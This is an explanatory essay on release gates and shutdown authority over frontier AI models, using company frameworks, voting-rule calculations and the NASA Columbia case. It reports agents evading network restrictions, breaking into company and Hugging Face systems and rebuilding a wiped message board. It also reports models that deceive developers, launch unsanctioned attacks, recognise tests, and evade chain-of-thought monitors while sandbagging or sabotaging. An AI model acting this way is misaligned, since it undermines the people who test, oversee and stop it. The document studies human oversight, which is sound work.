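# Human Release Gates and Emergency Shutdown Authority over Frontier AI Systems

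## What release gates and shutdown authority are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The companies that build such models, and sometimes governments, control them through release gates and shutdown authority. A release gate is a point in development that a model may pass only if named people approve. Shutdown authority is the recognised power to pause, restrict or switch off an AI system that is already running, or to order someone else to do so. Companies have written rules for these controls since 2023, mostly voluntarily, and the law has so far added few requirements on stopping AI systems. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and finds binding requirements on stopping in only seven.

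Both controls depend on a person who can say no. Following one model through its life shows where that person can stand.

### One model, from training to customers

Suppose a company builds a model, which we'll call Heron. Heron starts as a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Software trains the network by feeding it enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that pre-training, the stage that uses the most computation, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A later stage, post-training, refines the model for particular uses.

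The result is a very large file of numbers. The file does nothing until someone runs it, which anyone with a copy and enough hardware can do. Engineers call running it inference. Everything Heron does, from answering a question to operating a computer as an agent, is inference on some machine, so an order to shut Heron down is first of all an order to stop inference.

People can stop a model well before its release. Someone has to authorise the training run and can decline, and someone can interrupt the run once it has started. Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. It promised to test a model in training after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in method. It also promised to pause the run if a test showed signs of a dangerous ability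 and the matching safeguards were not ready.

Heron's first users will probably be the company's own staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment, defined as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*), and Anthropic has described substantial internal use of Claude Opus 4.7 before its release. Staff may use the model to write code or help train its successor. A gate on public release doesn't cover this use, so a company that wants to be able to refuse Heron access to its own systems needs a separate, earlier gate. Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent.

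The next stage is public release. The company can keep the weights on machines it owns or rents and let customers send requests to them, which means it can still cut off the service. If it instead publishes the weights for download, strangers can run their own copies, and the company cannot shut those down. The release gate is therefore the developer's last effective chance to stop a model whose weights will be published. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that when a decision cannot be undone, control exists only if someone can prevent or limit it beforehand.

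If Heron stays on machines the company controls, there are six occasions for a no.

| Occasion | What "no" means | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training is about to start | No training run | Heron never exists |
| A test during training gives a warning | Pause the run | Training continues |
| Staff want to start using Heron | Heron stays in testing | Heron stays in testing |
| The company wants to sell access | Heron stays inside the company | Heron stays inside the company |
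| Customers are using Heron and something looks wrong | Pause, restrict or switch off | Heron keeps running |
| A halted Heron might run again | Heron stays off | Heron stays off |

### When nobody answers

As the right-hand column shows, gates and shutdowns differ in what happens when no one acts. At a working gate, Heron does not move forward until someone approves it, even if the approver is ill, undecided, or waiting for one more test result. Once Heron is running, it keeps running until someone acts, so an absent or hesitant decision-maker leaves it in operation. Restart approval, the decision that a halted system may run again, works like a gate even though it comes after a shutdown, because the system stays halted until someone approves.

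Perez shows how much this matters in practice with a fatal accident involving an escalator, a machine far simpler than Heron. In February 2026, at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Anyone present could have pressed the marked stop button beside him, without permission or expertise. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed it, so the escalator kept running even though nobody had decided that it should. The man died ten days later.

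Perez also examined some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, using two language models from different laboratories to code each one, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis. That figure probably makes stopping look rarer than it is, since a system halted before it did any damage would not appear in a collection of harms. Still, it is high, as one would expect if continued operation is the default.

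There are good reasons to hesitate before shutting down a deployed model. A sudden stop can cause harm, just as an escalator that halts abruptly can injure the people on it, and customers who have built their work around Heron will suffer if it disappears. Refusing to release a model at the gate is less disruptive because nobody outside the company depends on it yet.

Either default can be reversed. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move past a preset level, so that nobody has to make the decision during a panic. A company could likewise have its software suspend Heron whenever a monitor detects an agreed sign of trouble. If the release rule is that Heron ships on Friday unless someone objects, the gate works like an off-switch, because someone has to act to stop the release.

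### Five decision rights

A decision right is a defined power over part of a decision. Five of them come up constantly with frontier models:

- recommend: advise for or against, with no power to bind anyone
- approve: give the yes without which the step cannot go ahead
- veto: give a no that the others must obey
- carry out: perform the act itself, for instance publish the model or cut off its servers
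- reverse: undo a decision that someone else has already made

Approval and veto are easy to confuse because both can block a release. But if the person holding the power does nothing, Heron is held back when its release requires their approval and released when they only have a veto.

One person can easily hold one of these powers without the others. Heron's head of safety testing may recommend against release but be unable to prevent it. The chief executive may approve the release without having the passwords to perform it. The on-call engineer can shut off the servers in a minute or two but may have no authority to decide to do so. A security chief with a veto can block Heron's release but cannot authorize it. The board may be able to reverse any of these decisions, provided it hears about them and meets in time.

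OpenAI's early rules show the same separation. The beta version of its *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2023) assigned one team to test models for catastrophic risks and report the results. A Safety Advisory Group, drawn from across the company and appointed by the chief executive's team, assessed each case and made recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designated, made the final decision, which the board could reverse. The group had no veto, and OpenAI specified that leadership could decide without the group's participation and that the group could not "filibuster". The 2025 version keeps the split between an advisory group that recommends and leaders who approve or reject.

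Rosenbacke and colleagues would not count most of this as control. Their test is whether a company can name the person who can stop a model, as distinct from people who may request a delay or publish their concerns. They note that outside evaluators can look and warn but generally cannot stop anything. This seems right as a definition of control, though it slightly understates the value of recommendations. Some chief executives will not want to overrule written advice because doing so leaves a record.

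One organisation can also order a stop that another has to carry out. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a related model with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later, by Perez's account, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied. It could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages and was restored worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the safeguard bypass that had worried the government.

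### Where the rules came from

Anthropic adopted the first company policy of this kind, which took effect on 19 September 2023. It credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team later became a separate organisation, METR. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous their abilities were, and set required safeguards for each level. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever it lacked the safeguards a model's level required. OpenAI's beta framework followed in December. It allowed release only of models whose risk after safeguards scored "medium" or lower, and further development only of those that scored "high" or lower. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, describes the common structure as "if-then", meaning that if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, stated safeguards or restrictions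 follow.

These documents covered gates in much more detail than shutdown. If Anthropic discovered that a deployed model was more dangerous than its tests had suggested, it planned to halt deployment to new customers and check existing uses for an emergency, but it expected that withdrawing the model would be unnecessary in most cases. OpenAI provided a fast-track process for sudden risks and called for safety drills at least once a year. A think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gave a fuller early account of how to handle models already in use. Its paper *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published in the same month as Anthropic's policy, set out a range of responses to dangers that emerge after release, up to emergency shutdown, and a process that ran from preparation and monitoring through execution to recovery. It listed harm to the company itself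 among the reasons a company might hold back from these responses.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and to publish a framework for staying below them. The companies also undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

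The press called this a kill switch. Sloan (2024) used the phrase in the *Fortune* article *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch' to prevent Terminator-style risks*, but noted that the agreement had no legal force and defined no specific thresholds. The name was also misleading because the companies had promised to keep a release gate closed, and the text gave nobody the power to shut down a model already in use. The agreement committed the companies to assigning roles and responsibilities but did not settle who should hold which right. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Bengio welcomed the deal but added that regulation would have to accompany it.

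By December 2025 twelve companies had published policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies contained conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight for halting development. None of the nine elements METR tracked was specifically about withdrawing a model from existing users. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had both rewritten their original documents, so the 2023 terms no longer describe what either company promises.

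### Three conditions for a working no

A formal right to stop an AI system does not by itself stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which is whether a system can be stopped, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should be. For Heron, this means that the person who holds the right must be willing to use it and able to act in time, and that the system must not prevent the action.

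Willingness to pause depends partly on money and competition. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier while its competitors carry on and the world is no safer. Anyone whose salary or shares depend on Heron's release will feel that pressure, as will a board that answers to investors. The researchers cite rocket launches as an arrangement that eases some of this pressure, because controllers ask every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch, so the person objecting doesn't have to win an argument.

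In one recent case, engineers recognised the problem too late. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. The engineers might all have been willing to stop the agents earlier, but they did not know there was anything to stop.

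The escalator in Somerville met the third condition by default, since an escalator does not work around its stop button. A capable agent might, and theorists call the difficulty of building one that does not "the shutdown problem". During the same OpenAI episode, the agents had been exchanging messages on a board they had built. OpenAI rebuilt the service they were using and wiped the board, but the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. This does not prove that they would have resisted a shutdown order, since nobody gave them one, but it does show that a group of agents may rebuild what an operator removes.

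A system can also undermine a gate by making the test evidence unreliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. If Heron behaved well only when it recognised a test, even a careful and independent approver would look at the results and approve its release.

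## How a company decides to release a model

The approver who reads those test results is usually an executive, and the results normally come with a recommendation. OpenAI has published enough of its procedure for us to follow Heron through it. The latest published rules are in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025.

### From tests to a decision

OpenAI tracks three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. For each, it sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", at which it requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at Critical creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model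 is High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many of the best-defended systems without human help.

Engineers first put Heron through automated capability tests, each with a score fixed in advance that suggests Heron may have reached a threshold. They test a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its most powerful settings, to learn what an attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on Heron's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out. If the automated results aren't enough, the company can commission slower work, such as laboratory studies by outside evaluators.

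Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether Heron has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which sets out how Heron could lead to severe harm, what measures are meant to prevent it, how well they work, and how much risk remains. Testers evaluate the safeguards by attacking them, for instance by trying to talk the model out of its refusals or by checking whether the monitors catch an agent that engineers have trained to misbehave.

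The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. As in 2023, the chief executive or a designee, whom the framework calls "OpenAI Leadership", decides whether to release Heron and accepts any remaining risk. The board does not have to vote first. Its Safety and Security Committee can look into the process and ask for reports, but the release goes ahead unless the directors use their power to reverse the decision.

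The advisory group's chair makes any final decisions on its behalf. Leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms. In a contested case, the chair alone could decide what the group recommends, and one other person could decide whether to release the model.

In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law. In it, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk. It also commits to recording why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. This record could later help anyone deciding whether to withdraw a model. The framework mostly refers to the 2025 rules for who makes the decision, though the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has an oversight role for European purposes.

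### Who holds which right

Other companies divide the work differently. The table draws on the 2025 versions of OpenAI's rules, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

| Company | Who recommends | Who approves | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | The board |
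| Anthropic | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports, with comments from other experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named, but the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust hear of the decision before it takes effect |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable | A corporate governance body, such as its AGI Safety Council | Nobody named |
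| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Nobody named |

A board can ordinarily overrule or replace its executives, even if the company's safety policy names nobody who can overrule them. But directors who have this power in writing know that they can use it, and staff know where to take an objection.

The natural reading of Anthropic's arrangement is that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both agree to a release, so either could block it. At OpenAI, the chief executive can approve a release even if the head of the advisory group objects.

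### One veto or a majority

When several people share an approval, a lot depends on how they settle disagreements. Suppose three reviewers consider Heron. Each has a 0.7 probability of catching an unsafe model and a 0.1 probability of wrongly objecting to a safe one, and for now we assume their mistakes are independent.

If any one of the three reviewers can veto the release, an unsafe Heron is released only when all three miss the problem, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%. But a safe Heron needs all three approvals, which it gets with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the reviewers block it 27.1% of the time.

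Under majority rule, an unsafe Heron passes if at least two of the three reviewers miss the problem, which has probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. A safe Heron is blocked only if at least two reviewers object, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

| Rule | Unsafe model passes | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three can veto | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Majority of three | 21.6% | 2.8% |
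| One reviewer decides alone | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of three can approve | 65.7% | 0.1% |

The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, several people can each launch projects alone, so another may still approve a project that one rejects. Hierarchies stop more bad projects than polyarchies do, but also more good ones. Which does better depends on how common bad projects are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

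For Heron, the single veto lets through 18.9 percentage points fewer of the unsafe models than majority rule does, but blocks 24.3 points more of the safe ones. If one model in twenty is unsafe, the single veto is the better rule when releasing an unsafe model is more than (0.95 × 0.243) / (0.05 × 0.189), or about 24, times as bad as holding back a safe one. The actual ratio is surely much higher than 24 for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, but it may well be lower for a small update to a weak model, which is a reason to reserve the single veto for dangerous cases.

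OpenAI's procedure doesn't match any row exactly. Its gate is as good as the advisory group if the chief executive always follows the group, but amounts to one reviewer deciding alone if the chief executive ignores it.

Developers as a group also form a polyarchy, because each decides separately and the public is exposed as soon as any of them approves a release. No company can fix this by tightening its own gate. If three companies each had an equally unsafe model and a single-veto gate, at least one would release its model 7.9% of the time (1 − 0.973³). With majority rule at each company, the figure would be 51.8%.

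The assumption of independence matters even more than the voting rule. If all three reviewers always miss the same problems, an unsafe Heron passes 30% of the time under either rule. Reviewers at one company read the same report and probably learned the same methods for interpreting it. An outsider with different evidence should therefore help more than another colleague would, and OpenAI allows its advisory group to ask independent experts for an opinion.

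### The rules as the threshold came closer

OpenAI has changed its standard for releasing a model since the 2023 draft, but has hardly changed who applies it. The company applied the draft's "medium" limit by rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model. OpenAI called this approach flawed in 2025. Version 2 drops the low and medium levels and allows the company to release a model rated High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also moves persuasion out of the framework and gives safety drills a lower priority.

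The change is reasonable because a model that refuses in a test may still comply when a cleverer user asks, so a low score with safeguards switched on can be falsely reassuring. But a judgement is harder to check than a score. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible, and much better on the risk of a misaligned model inside the company. However, it objected that OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that a safeguard works, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

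The hardest case for these rules came in August 2026, when OpenAI found that its upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. At that level, the 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework. By then it had slowed some of its training. It confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December.

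OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of its full activity, and tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) that Astra had to pass before staff could use it. A defender can say that these measures are the Critical safeguards OpenAI's own rule called for, so ending the halt did not break the rule. I don't think the published wording excludes that reading. But OpenAI wanted to release Astra, and it wrote the standard itself within a few weeks and judged that Astra met it.

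As with a release, the advisory group recommends changes to the framework and leadership decides whether to make them. So an executive can approve loosening a rule that is supposed to restrain them, though the board can reverse the decision.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month the release gate stopped a model. On 28 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

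Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that Astra 6.1 had scored poorly on alignment tests. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. These faults are worse in combination, because a user can't correct overstepping that the model hides.

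Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. Under the 2025 rules, it belonged to the chief executive or a designee. The public accounts do not show what the advisory group recommended or whether the board committee reviewed the case. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, welcomed the decision but wanted a way to determine how such decisions are made. Barez noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, in the same collection, pointed out that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

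It's also hard to connect the decision to the written rules. OpenAI's thresholds measure a model's capabilities, not tendencies such as deception and overstepping. The framework deals with those mainly through the Safeguards Report, where staff may argue that a model shows "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception. The framework doesn't quantify this, so an outsider can't tell which standard GPT-6.1 Astra missed, or by how much. I find it encouraging that OpenAI held back a model over conduct for which it had published no fixed limit, but the same discretion would have let it release the model.

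Jackson expected people to call OpenAI's decision a publicity exercise, but thought the harm to OpenAI made that less likely. The news broke on the eve of the company's developer conference, some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and there were signs that investors disliked talk of unsafe models. Jackson concluded that OpenAI had probably decided correctly, but that no private company should be making such decisions.

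That same day, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It had invented identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. OpenAI's release evidence was more favourable. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be right, because a model may behave well in routine coding and badly in a cyberattack exercise. But an approver who sees only one result will get a very different impression of the model depending on which one it is.

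The next Astra release came seven weeks after the cancellation. On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as an aspiration. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

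GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, came out the next day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both were rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and that Astra was also rated High for self-improvement. The timing alone doesn't establish that the outside assessors examined Astra before its release, let alone that they could have stopped it.

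OpenAI had said in September that it would keep GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings, so GPT-6.2 Astra may be built on the same base as the model it shelved, with fixes. If so, Barez's warning applies: training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause, and the improvement also needs to hold on other tests.

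### Use inside the company

The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing, so a gate on public release would not have stopped it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on that model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

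The 2025 framework covered only part of internal use. It applied to a new agent used solely by staff if the agent substantially advanced the frontier of capability. A model rated High in cybersecurity needed safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

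OpenAI has since gone further and, since August, has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI says this uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. Astra is also subject to the alignment test before internal use, a real gate that OpenAI describes as "blocking".

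By November, OpenAI was setting out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk*. In 2025, Google DeepMind similarly extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

Some risk will always come before the gate, though, because someone has to run Heron to test it. A capable agent can do damage during the test, as the Hugging Face incident showed, so until the test ends the company depends on containment and on people watching.

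### What competitors do

A company also has to decide whether to keep its release requirements when a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's policy allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the rival.

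The reasoning is about marginal risk, the harm that one more release adds. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a dangerous pathogen, keeping Heron from giving the same explanation protects few people. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. The company would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

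I see two weaknesses in this. First, OpenAI would itself decide whether its conditions had been met, and "does not meaningfully increase" leaves it a lot of room when a rival's model is already out. Second, OpenAI could lower its standards to just above those of the least careful developer. Its promise to stay more careful than its rival does prevent an all-out race downwards, because two companies can't each be more careful than the other. The clause also requires a public announcement, so outsiders should be able to see if OpenAI uses it.

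In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models.

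Anthropic also said it changed the policy because tests often could not show clearly whether a model was past a threshold, and because a company acting alone probably could not achieve some of the old policy's strongest safeguards. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds public goals for safety and regular risk reports.

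Whether this correction was reasonable depends largely on whether Rosenbacke and colleagues are right that a pause by one company alone may not make the world safer. The three-company calculation above supports them, since one company's strict gate reduces the overall risk little when the others' gates are loose.

But competition was already well known in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and a company that withdraws the promise as its models become more dangerous does so at about the time it might have mattered. OpenAI's later decisions are also some evidence against the idea that no company can slow down before its rivals do. OpenAI slowed Astra in August and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September without waiting for rivals to do the same. These delays were short, and it's hard to say whether a company could survive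 a long one.

Anthropic maintained that summer that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company insisted its safety measures were solid enough, days before OpenAI announced its own slowdown. Anthropic may have been right, but without the old commitment, outsiders had no fixed promise to pause that they could check its claim against.

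### Tests that a model recognises

Every approver described so far relies on test results, which are less reliable if the model recognises the test. In the UK institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra often appeared aware that the situation was not real. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, said the behaviour was still concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it attacked even targets it had stated were real.

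Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes it is in a game may attack more freely than it would in a real situation. For a release decision, this error is less dangerous than making the model look safer than it is, which can happen because good behaviour is weak evidence when the model knew it was being watched. Bad behaviour in a test is still a warning, even if the model suspected a simulation.

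OpenAI's own findings on Astra make the problem worse. The company reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, partly to catch this sort of thing. OpenAI found that Astra could control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and when they told it to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes evade them too.

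OpenAI replies that these results come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also found no sign of hidden messages in the model's reasoning. OpenAI's distinction between what Astra can do and what it tends to do is fair, but the evidence for the latter comes from alignment tests, which are less reliable if the model can recognise them.

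Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that an unsafe Heron recognises its tests and behaves perfectly during them, so that its flaw never reaches the report. In the remaining cases, each of the three reviewers catches the flaw with probability 0.875, which keeps the average at 0.7. If any one reviewer can veto the release, the unsafe model passes with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20.2%, compared with 2.7% when the reviewers' mistakes were independent. Under majority rule, it passes 23.4% of the time. The veto loses most of its advantage over majority rule because all three reviewers read the same misleading report.

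Better evidence would improve release decisions more than additional reviewers would. Under the 2025 framework, staff should respond to deliberate underperformance by finding a testing method that overcomes it or, failing that, by assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. It's sensible to treat a model's abilities as dangerous when tests can't rule that out, and OpenAI reports that it has done so with some models. The equivalent for honesty is less clear, because a company that assumed the worst about its models' intentions would release almost nothing.

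Another option is to build tests from real work, as with the 54,000 coding tasks drawn from the company's own use. Such tests should be harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary use. OpenAI has also extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to outside customers' use of Astra with tools, to catch some of what the release tests missed.

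## What makes the people with a veto independent

Even with good evidence, an approver may release Heron because refusing would mean losing a job, a fortune, or the goodwill of colleagues. Companies often call their directors and trustees "independent", but the word means little unless they say whom those people are independent of. A practical test is to ask what would happen to a veto holder, and to the veto itself, the day after they used it.

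### Seven requirements

| Requirement | Test | Pressure it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Can anyone who wants the release dismiss the holder? | Fear of losing the post |
| Pay and shareholdings | Does the holder get richer if Heron ships? | Personal gain |
| Legal duty | Must the holder put safety ahead of profit? | Claims that a refusal wrongs the shareholders |
| Access to evidence and staff | Can the holder question engineers without going through management? | Selective reporting |
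| Separate budget | Who can cut the money for the holder's own experts? | Slow starvation |
| Power to act alone | Does the release stop even if the chief executive disagrees? | Being ignored |
| Public record | Will outsiders learn of a refusal, or of an approval over objections? | Quiet persuasion |

Shareholdings are the easiest conflict of interest to quantify. If a reviewer owns $5 million of the company's stock and Heron's launch would raise the price by 2%, approval is worth $100,000 to that reviewer. An honest person may well refuse anyway, but it would be odd to design a release process in which the reviewer gives up $100,000 by refusing.

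A serious failure on one requirement can make meeting the others useless. For example, a director who owns no shares, is hard to remove and has a strict duty to the public still can't block a release if nobody tells her about it beforehand.

### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for military cameras to photograph the damage, but mission managers cancelled the request. Those managers were also trying to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 2004. The chair of the mission's management team was due to help run the next launch, which a serious foam problem would have delayed.

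The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, blamed the loss of the shuttle on NASA's organisation as well as on the foam that struck its wing. The shuttle programme paid for much of its own safety oversight, and the managers responsible for launch dates could also waive technical requirements. The board recommended a separate technical authority that would set the standards, hold the sole right to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to fly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". The board drew partly on the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began after the loss of the *Thresher* in 1963. The Navy has not lost a submarine certified under that programme.

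NASA partly separated technical approval from programme management. By 2005 it had made its chief engineer the Independent Technical Authority, and individual engineers held warrants to approve or refuse departures from the standards in their fields. It also set up an engineering and safety centre that could run its own tests. In 2006 it replaced the warrants with a system run through its field centres. Technical staff still reported separately from programme managers and could appeal disagreements up to the administrator, NASA's head.

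That June, before the second flight after the accident, Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the chief safety officer, both voted "no-go" because foam from another part of the tank might destroy the shuttle. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged and that waiting would only increase schedule pressure later. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew would have that refuge. *Discovery* flew safely in July.

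So NASA had independent advice but no independent veto, and the final decision belonged to someone who answered for schedule and cost. That was less than the board had asked for, but still a large improvement on 2003, when the engineers' worries never reached anyone above middle management. In 2006 the objection reached the top in writing, and the public knew about it within days. Neither objector suffered for it. O'Connor kept the safety job until 2011, and Scolese became acting administrator in 2009.

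The shuttle's later safety record is only weak evidence that it became safer. It flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and even at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was (111/113)²², or about 68%.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board in 2023 met several of the requirements on paper. A nonprofit controlled the company, the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, and the outside directors held no equity. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

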